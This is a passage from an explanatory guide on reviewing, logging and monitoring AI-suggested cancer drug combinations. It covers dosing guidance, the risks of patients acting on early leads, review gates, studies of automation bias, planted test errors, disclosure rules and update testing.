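FDA's *Optimizing the Dosage of Human Prescription Drugs and Biological Products* (2024), which is final but not binding, recommends comparing several doses, ideally in randomised groups. Developers traditionally raised the dose until too many patients had severe side effects, then used the highest dose below that, but many modern drugs work about as well at lower doses. Lower doses could make some pairs with overlapping toxicity usable, since halving a dose doesn't always halve the benefit. FDA also wants sponsors to study drug interactions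 early, and to do more dose-finding if existing data don't support the dose for a new combination. A sponsor therefore can't simply copy the doses from the two drugs' labels, and has even less basis for taking them from a synergy plot.

### When patients and doctors act on early leads

These safeguards don't apply to a patient who already has both drugs at home. People have acted on weak evidence about cheap drugs before. In March 2020, a small French study suggested that hydroxychloroquine with the antibiotic azithromycin cleared the coronavirus faster. Both drugs can disturb the heart's rhythm. That month, doctors in specialties that rarely prescribe hydroxychloroquine or the related chloroquine wrote 75,569 new prescriptions for them, up from 1,143 in February, according to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The large RECOVERY trial later found that hydroxychloroquine didn't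 help hospital patients. Within 28 days, 27% of those given the drug had died, compared with 25% of those given usual care.

Yamaguchi and colleagues (2021) described an 80-year-old woman with lung cancer who developed severe liver injury while receiving pembrolizumab. She had also been taking fenbendazole, a worming drug for animals, because of claims on social media. Her liver recovered after she stopped taking fenbendazole, which is closely related to mebendazole, one of the drugs in GPT-4's leads.

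Doctors sometimes prescribe such combinations themselves. The Care Oncology Clinic, a private clinic in London, has offered metformin, atorvastatin, doxycycline and mebendazole alongside standard treatment. In 2019, it published encouraging survival figures for 95 patients with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer, but the study had no control group. Patients who live long enough and feel well enough to attend a private clinic would probably do better than average even without the extra drugs.

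A tool that favours affordable, approved drugs makes its suggestions easier to test but also easier to misuse. King's College London's *AI Helps Discover Surprising Drug Combos for Breast Cancer Treatment* (2025) announced the GPT-4 results as "unexpected combinations of everyday drugs". It names simvastatin and disulfiram and describes a strong effect on breast cancer cells, though the pair outperformed the better single drug by less than 5 percentage points on average. It also suggests that using approved drugs makes fast-tracking more likely. It says that the tests took place in a laboratory, but it gives no concentrations and doesn't warn readers against trying the pair. It isn't known whether any patient acted on the announcement.

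Disulfiram isn't harmless. It causes a violent and occasionally fatal reaction with alcohol, and in rare cases it destroys the liver. A university could announce the same result like this:

> In laboratory dishes, simvastatin and disulfiram together harmed slightly more breast cancer cells than the better of the two drugs alone. Halving the cells' viability with simvastatin alone took about 200 times the level a normal tablet produces in the blood. We did not test the pair in animals or people, and we don't know whether it is safe or helps patients. Disulfiram can cause dangerous reactions, including with alcohol. We ask readers not to take these drugs for cancer outside a clinical trial, and to tell their oncologist if they already do.

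This would get less press coverage, and some patients will reasonably object that they don't have time to wait for a trial. A doctor and such a patient may decide that a cheap drug with well-known risks is worth trying. The doctor should then check it against everything else the patient takes, agree with the patient in advance on when to stop, and record what happens so that others can learn from it. To make that conversation easier, the announcement should print the concentrations and known interactions next to the drug names, since journalists and chatbots will repeat the names even if they leave out the rest.

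## Organising human review, records and monitoring

Checking a lead's sources takes an hour or two, and comparing a test concentration with the level in patients' blood takes a few minutes. But a busy team will skip both unless a named person has to do them before work can continue. It is sensible to require these checks before the laboratory buys compounds, before it uses animals, and before anyone proposes a trial, because mistakes become more expensive at each stage.

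### Three gates

| | Before laboratory spending | Before animal work | Before a trial proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | A pharmacologist or cancer biologist who didn't build or run the tool | The same person, a toxicologist, a statistician and someone from outside the project | An oncologist who treats this cancer, a clinical pharmacologist, a statistician and a patient representative |
| Evidence required | Two different drugs; sources that support the main statements; a concentration that patients can reach | Hits repeated on different days and in several cell lines; results in non-cancerous cells; known toxicities and interactions | Animal data on benefit and harm; a justified dose of each drug; reasons to expect that each drug contributes |
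| Power to stop | The reviewer can reject a lead; a second reviewer can overrule this in writing | Any reviewer can stop the work | Any reviewer can stop the proposal; only new evidence reopens it |
| Time allowed | Two hours per lead, within a week | Two days per pair, within three weeks | A week per pair, within two months |

No regulator sets these times or powers, and a team should adjust them. The gates are internal and come before the animal-ethics committee, the regulator and the trial's ethics board make their decisions.

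Rejections are easier to overrule at the first gate because wrongly rejecting a good pair there often does more harm than testing a bad one. If a pair will be tested in spare wells, the reviewer may only need to confirm that the two names refer to different drugs and that staff can handle them safely. At the later gates, a mistake can harm animals or patients, so one objection is enough to stop a lead. If a reviewer doesn't answer by the deadline, the lead should wait, because otherwise an overworked reviewer could approve it by not replying.

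Reviewers at the second gate should read the laboratory's measurements and write down their own view before they see the tool's rationale, so that their approval doesn't just repeat the one given at the first gate.

Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose a similar system for AI in hospitals, with five gates that each have measurable indicators, a responsible person and a criterion for stopping. They acknowledge that nobody has validated it prospectively and that there is little evidence that governance processes reduce harm to patients. The three gates above are also untested, so a team should collect enough data to find out whether its reviewers improve the choice of leads.

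### Why a reviewer's presence isn't enough

Duke Health's *Comment* summarises four conditions for meaningful oversight of medical AI: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it, and the practical ability to intervene. A reviewer of drug pairs can easily lack all four. A postdoc may not know that the tool searches only abstracts, and may receive 60 leads on Friday for an order on Monday, with too little time to assess them. If the laboratory head has already promised a pair to a funder, the postdoc has little authority to reject it. If the compounds have already arrived, rejecting the pair saves less.

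*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) adds that the overseer has to want to reduce the risk. A reviewer whose next paper depends on the lead may lack that motivation, which is the main reason to include someone from outside the project in the review before animal work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that staff be able to override the AI without harming their careers. A laboratory that praises staff for the number of leads they process would not be following this recommendation.

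Adding a second reviewer can make review worse if each assumes that the other is checking. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) provide a template for recording who oversees an AI system, what they monitor and how they can intervene. When they filled it in for a hiring system, they found this risk with its two official overseers. To avoid this when reviewing drug pairs, one reviewer could check the sources and the other the doses and toxicities, and each could sign only for their own part.

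Reviewers' confidence isn't a good measure of how well they are doing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced work with hidden defects. Those who missed the defects were often highly confident, partly because they ran generic checks that couldn't reveal them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that showed an agent's assumptions and the task's requirements. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but they weren't meaningfully more accurate, so a developer relying on their feedback alone would have concluded that the interface worked.

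### Judging before seeing the tool's rank

The best-supported way to reduce over-reliance on the AI is to have reviewers commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. A reviewer would get the two drug names, the cancer and the source passages, record "accept" or "reject" with a reason, and only then see the AI's rank, score and rationale.

The clearest evidence comes from Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*. Trainee teachers in China chose a teaching plan and a reason for it in 12 classroom scenarios. Half of the AI's recommendations were good, and the other half contained a plausible mistake. The table compares people who answered before seeing the advice with people who saw it first:

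| | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct after misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied the misleading advice completely | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Correct after good advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |

Judging first gained 16 percentage points when the advice was misleading and lost one when it was good. On these estimates, it is worthwhile if more than about 6% of the advice is misleading. But the loss with good advice is uncertain. It could be about 12 points, the pessimistic end of its confidence interval, and judging first would then be worthwhile only if at least 43% of the advice was misleading.

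An older experiment, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), shows how much over-reliance can remain despite measures to reduce it. In it, 199 people had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictures of meals, with help from a simulated AI that misidentified that ingredient a quarter of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who were shown its suggestion and explanation straight away followed the suggestion 64% of the time. Making people answer first, wait 30 seconds or click to see the suggestion reduced this to 48%. It also raised how often they identified the right ingredient from 8% to 27%, but people without any AI did so 49% of the time.

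Other results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three such interventions failed to reduce bias in psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 doctors diagnose written cases, either seeing the AI's opinion first or judging first. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% and those who judged first scored 82%, a difference that could easily be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher. The AI scored close to 90% by itself, so the doctors had little bad advice to resist.

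*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study in which people practised checking health claims with an AI that was always right. About eight days later, those who had seen the evidence before the AI's answer did no better without AI than those who had seen the answer first, and if anything did slightly worse. Judging a claim before seeing the AI's answer may therefore protect people from bad advice without improving their ability to judge claims on their own.

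Most drug-pair leads fail, so the task is more like Yan's than the doctors'. Judging first is therefore a reasonable default, although nobody has tested it on drug pairs. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments on oversight use artificial tasks, and results from a classroom quiz may not apply to a laboratory meeting.

Reviewers must also keep their own judgement out of the tool's prompt. In a sample of cases from the doctors' trial, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the AI had been given those diagnoses first, and in 3% when it had not. A pharmacologist who types "I like drugs A and B, what do you think?" may get agreement that means very little. The team should save the tool's ranking before anyone enters their preferred drugs.

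A possible variation is to show the advice only when it contradicts the reviewer. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* tested this with people deciding whether two photographs showed the same person. They kept 84% of their correct answers when the advice was wrong, but also kept 41% of their wrong answers when the advice was right. Overall accuracy didn't improve significantly.

A tool could also withhold its least reliable predictions. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians and found that it reduced the harm from wrong advice but increased the number of conditions they missed. A combination tool that hides uncertain pairs should therefore show how many it has hidden, so that the reviewer doesn't mistake a missing pair for a bad one.

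### Writing the case against a lead

A machine-written rationale nearly always supports the lead, so someone has to look for the case against it. Before accepting a lead, the reviewer could write two or three sentences on the most likely reason it will fail and what would settle the question. For example, the reviewer might write, "Both drugs suppress bone marrow, so the pair may be too toxic at these doses. Test it in normal marrow cells before mice."

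The nearest evidence is about reading objections rather than writing them. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which people relied less on wrong AI advice after reading why it might be wrong than after reading the usual supporting explanation. Writing an objection takes more thought, so it may work better, but reviewers can also start writing "may be toxic" on every form. A team can check for this by reading twenty forms together and seeing whether the objections are so general that they would fit any pair of drugs.

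An LLM can draft the objections, preferably in a new session that doesn't contain the original rationale. The objections should point to passages the reviewer can check quickly. In five studies with 731 people, which *AI Watchdog* also cites, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone.

### Mixing in leads from other sources

Reviewers who know that every lead came from the same tool will find it hard to keep their opinion of the tool out of their judgement of each lead. The team can give them a list of 20 leads, with 12 from the tool, four from a pharmacologist and four drawn at random, and hide where each came from. All 20 need the same format, because a polished paragraph would reveal which leads came from the tool. The simplest solution is to show only the drug names and cited sources.

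None of the experiments above tested this remedy directly. Its main advantage is providing comparison groups, which most published laboratory tests lack. If reviewers accept random drug pairs as often as the tool's suggestions, either the tool or the reviewers are adding little.

Mixed lists don't show whether review itself helps. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) argues for comparing a human-AI team with both the human alone and the AI alone. In its data from a melanoma diagnosis study, clinicians with AI support scored 8.4 points better than clinicians alone but 2.1 points worse than the AI alone (about two standard errors). On a coding benchmark, the team was clearly best, passing 31% of tasks, compared with 19% for the humans alone and under 1% for the AI alone.

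A laboratory can make the same comparison by testing a few leads that its reviewers rejected for scientific reasons, along with the accepted ones. If 24% of accepted leads succeed and so do 24% of rejected ones, the reviewers are only reducing the number of tests, and a coin could do that more cheaply. (Leads rejected as hazardous to staff should stay rejected.)

### Planting known-bad leads

Airport security has used planted errors for years. Software adds images of fictitious guns and explosives to X-rays of real luggage, and when screeners spot one, it immediately tells them the image was a test. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must take more training. People miss rare targets more often than common ones. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that planted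 threats make targets more common and give screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never get.

For drug pairs, the person who plants the errors should start with a lead whose sources the team has already verified and change one thing. They could swap in a second name for the same drug, change 0.5 micromolar to 0.05, or replace a supporting paper with one that reports the opposite. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) recommends this design because the tester can see whether the reviewer found the planted error or rejected the lead for another reason. It also compares a neutral request with an explicit instruction to look for errors. A reviewer who finds the error only when told to look has the necessary knowledge but isn't using it in ordinary work.

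A perfect score on a small test is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a reviewer catches 10 of 10 planted errors. If the reviewer's true miss rate is $m$, the chance of catching all ten is $(1-m)^{10}$. This falls to 5% when

$$m = 1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26$$

so the reviewer could still miss up to about 26% of such errors (the one-sided 95% upper bound). To bring the bound below 10%, the reviewer would have to catch 29 out of 29, and for 5%, 59 out of 59. Two planted errors a month would give 24 in a year and, if the reviewer caught them all, a bound of about 12%. The result also applies only to the kinds of error in the test. Someone who always notices duplicate drug names may never check a concentration.

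The team should tell staff that it plants errors in some leads, because secret tests would damage trust, but it should not reveal which leads. One person outside the review should keep the list of planted leads and remove them all before anyone orders compounds. The test should also include sound leads, to expose a reviewer who rejects everything.

### What to log for each lead

A spreadsheet is enough if one row follows each lead from proposal to result. It should contain:

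- **Origin:** who or what proposed the pair, the date, the provenance record, the prompt and settings, and a link to the complete raw output.
- **Review:** the reviewer's name, what they could see, their judgement before and after seeing the rank, their reasons, the objection they wrote, and the minutes they spent.
- **Decision:** accepted, rejected or still waiting, and who overruled whom.
- **Test:** the success criterion, the cells and doses, the result, and whether the controls worked.
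- **Later events:** retractions, errors that someone found afterwards, and every grant, paper or protocol that cites the lead.

The log has to include rejected and untested leads. Without them, the team cannot calculate an acceptance rate, test a sample of the rejections, or recognise a pair it has already rejected. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* treats edits, overrides and rejections as evidence of how well an AI tool works. A sudden drop in overrides can mean either that the tool has improved or that reviewers have stopped reading its suggestions.

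A script that automatically saves each request to the model and each reply is more reliable than asking people to remember to save them. Yan generated the first drafts of the experiment's recommendations with GPT-4 but didn't archive the exact prompt or settings, and had to reconstruct the instructions afterwards. This mattered little because the experiment used fixed, saved texts rather than live answers from the model, but it could matter a lot when a laboratory wants to reproduce a ranking.

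The log should also contain enough detail for an incident report if something goes wrong. Sebin and Karaman Sebin recommend recording the product version, intended use, input, output, user's response, consequences and correction, along with how often people used the system. The frequency of use matters because three bad leads out of 30 call for a different response than three out of 3,000.

### What to disclose in papers and grant applications

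Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. These require authors to describe their use of AI in both the cover letter and the manuscript, and don't allow a chatbot to be an author. If AI contributed to the research itself, the description belongs in the methods section. For a drug pair, a useful disclosure would be:

> We used version 2.3 of the tool, with the database release of 4 May 2026, to rank 4,950 pairs of approved drugs. A pharmacologist reviewed the top 40 and rejected 18. We tested the other 22, and four met the criterion we had set in advance. The supplement contains the prompt, the full ranking, the reasons for each rejection and all 22 results.

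A reader couldn't tell from the statement "We used AI to identify promising combinations" whether the four successes came from 22 tests or 200, though some journals might accept it.

Funders have different rules on using AI in grant applications. Since September 2025, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has not considered applications, or sections of them, to be the applicant's original ideas if AI "substantially developed" them. It is unclear how this applies when a model trained on screening data ranked the drug pair and the applicants designed the study. The problem is more serious if an LLM proposed the pair, the mechanism and the experiments, and wrote them up. Applicants in that position should ask NIH before submitting. In the UK, a group of large funders including Wellcome and Cancer Research UK agreed in 2023 that applicants should acknowledge any use of generative AI in their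 applications. These policies change often, so the team should read the current version for each submission.

### Keeping unpublished data confidential

Pasting unpublished drug-screen results into a chatbot sends them to another company. Depending on the account, the provider may store them, let staff read them or use them to train future models. Before uploading data, the team should check the contract's terms on training, storage time and access. It should also check its agreements with collaborators, which may forbid sharing even if the provider promises confidentiality. Tumour sequences need particular care because a genome can identify a patient even without a name.

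Agents can also leak information through their searches. If an agent with access to confidential results looks up "drug A drug B PANC-1 synergy" on the web, the search company learns which drug pair the laboratory is interested in. The team can let the agent search first and add the private data later, in a session without web access.

For the most sensitive data, the laboratory can run an open-weight LLM on its own computers. That model is usually weaker, but the laboratory controls when it changes. Replacing drug names with codes works for some statistical analyses, but it prevents an LLM from using most of its information about the drugs. If the team may want a patent, it should speak to the university's technology transfer office before sharing the drug pair, because public disclosure before filing can rule out a patent in many countries.

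Peer reviewers also have a duty of confidentiality. NIH forbids its reviewers to use generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques. Under the journal editors' recommendations, reviewers should not upload manuscripts to software that can't guarantee confidentiality.

### Rerunning the same questions after every update

A tool's output can change even if its developer doesn't change the code, because the literature, databases and LLM it relies on change. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* makes a similar point about hospitals, where performance can shift because patients, devices or coding systems have changed. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a national US model for veterans' health whose positive predictive value fell over time.

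The team should therefore keep a fixed set of test questions and rerun it after every update, and every three months even without a known one. Forty questions could include:

- 20 pairs with known results from an unpublished screen, half of them synergistic;
- 5 pairs that the tool should recognise as one drug under two names;
- 5 dangerous pairs, such as itraconazole with simvastatin;
- 5 claims from retracted papers;
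- 5 requests outside the context of use, such as advice about a patient.

The team should run each test question at least three times, because an LLM's answers vary. It should also decide in advance which results block an update. Recommending a dangerous drug pair without a warning should block the update immediately, while a change in the order of the top ten drug combinations only needs someone to look at the reasons. The team has to keep the questions private, or a later model may have learned the answers.

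A forty-question test will detect a serious fault but not a small decline. If four answers change from right to wrong and none change the other way, chance would produce such a one-sided result about one time in eight. The team can also run a new version for a month, saving its rankings but hiding them from the people choosing leads. It then compares both versions with the laboratory results before switching. If the new version is worse, the team keeps the old one, provided the company still offers it.

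### When a run of failures means something

Suppose a tool is credited with a 20% hit rate, and the next 15 leads all fail. If the rate is still 20% and the tests are independent, the chance of this is

$$0.8^{15} \approx 0.035$$

or 3.5%. That justifies an investigation, starting with the laboratory's positive controls, because a bad batch of cells can make every lead fail. The team should then look for an update, a new kind of cancer or drug, or a change in who selects the leads.

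The 3.5% applies to 15 tests chosen in advance, such as the first 15 after an update. Someone who watches 100 tests has about a 50% chance of seeing 15 failures in a row somewhere, even if the tool hasn't changed. The rule also misses most real declines. If the hit rate had halved to 10%, all 15 leads would fail only 21% of the time.

Counting hits in blocks of 50 works better. A block would contain five or fewer hits about 5% of the time if the true hit rate were 20%, and 62% of the time if it were 10%. A laboratory that tests 20 leads a month would take two and a half months to complete each block, so the fixed questions will usually reveal a serious fault sooner.

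### An assurance case for one modest claim

An assurance case sets out a claim, the argument for it, the evidence and the gaps. Engineers use assurance cases for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants, where no single test can prove safety. The example below uses invented results for the kind of experiment described earlier, in which a laboratory tests drug pairs suggested by the tool alongside random pairs.

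The claim is that, among pairs of approved drugs from our list, the 50 that version 2.3 of the tool ranks highest contain more hits in PANC-1 cells than 50 random pairs.

| Argument | Evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| The comparison was fair | Same drug list and plates; coded drug names; hit criterion signed before the test | Only one laboratory has done it |
| The tool's pairs did better | 12 hits in 50 against 3 in 50 (p = 0.02) | The true advantage could be anywhere from 4 to 32 percentage points |
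| The tool wasn't just repeating published results | A search found earlier reports of 2 of the 12 hits; without those pairs, the result is 10 in 48 against 3 in 50 (p = 0.04) | The search may have missed results in supplements or conference talks |
| The version in use performs like the one we tested | 39 of 40 fixed questions correct last month | A small decline would go unnoticed |
| People use the ranking only for this screen | Permitted use printed above every ranking; no other use in the log | Copied spreadsheets don't appear in the log |

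The argument supports using the ranking to fill a screening plate, but not using it for another cell line or bypassing the pharmacologist, whose own choices might do just as well. Stating the claim this narrowly makes it possible to say what would overturn it, such as a second laboratory finding no difference.

Assurance cases can also create false confidence, because the people who write them usually want the claim to be true. A British Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that its safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed an aircraft with a long service record was already safe. Someone who doesn't benefit from the tool should therefore write the "gap" column, or at least try to add to it.

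### A minimum version for a small group

For a laboratory that tests 20 leads a month, source checks take about 30 hours, at an hour and a half per lead. Logging, two planted errors and the fixed questions could add another ten, bringing the total to a quarter of a full-time job. A group of five people can't easily spare that time. One could reasonably argue that the group would do more good by spending it on experiments, especially since nobody has shown that this kind of review improves the results.

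A group that tests five leads a month could manage with about 11 hours:

1. Write half a page on what the tool may be used for, and put it at the top of every ranking.
2. Save every prompt, version and raw output with a script.
3. Have one person judge each lead from its names and sources before seeing the rank, and write one specific objection.
4. Log every lead in one spreadsheet, including the rejected ones.
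5. Plant one error a month. If the reviewer catches all 12 in a year, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 22%.
6. Rerun ten fixed questions after each update, and count tests and hits.
7. Before animal work, get a signed opinion from someone outside the group who can say no.

The group can leave out the committees and reduce the assurance case to a paragraph. If the leads only fill spare wells, it can also skip most of the source checks and the written objections. The outside opinion is the hardest part to get for free, but two laboratories with similar tools can review each other's leads under a confidentiality agreement. They can also plant errors for each other, so that someone outside each review keeps the list of planted errors.
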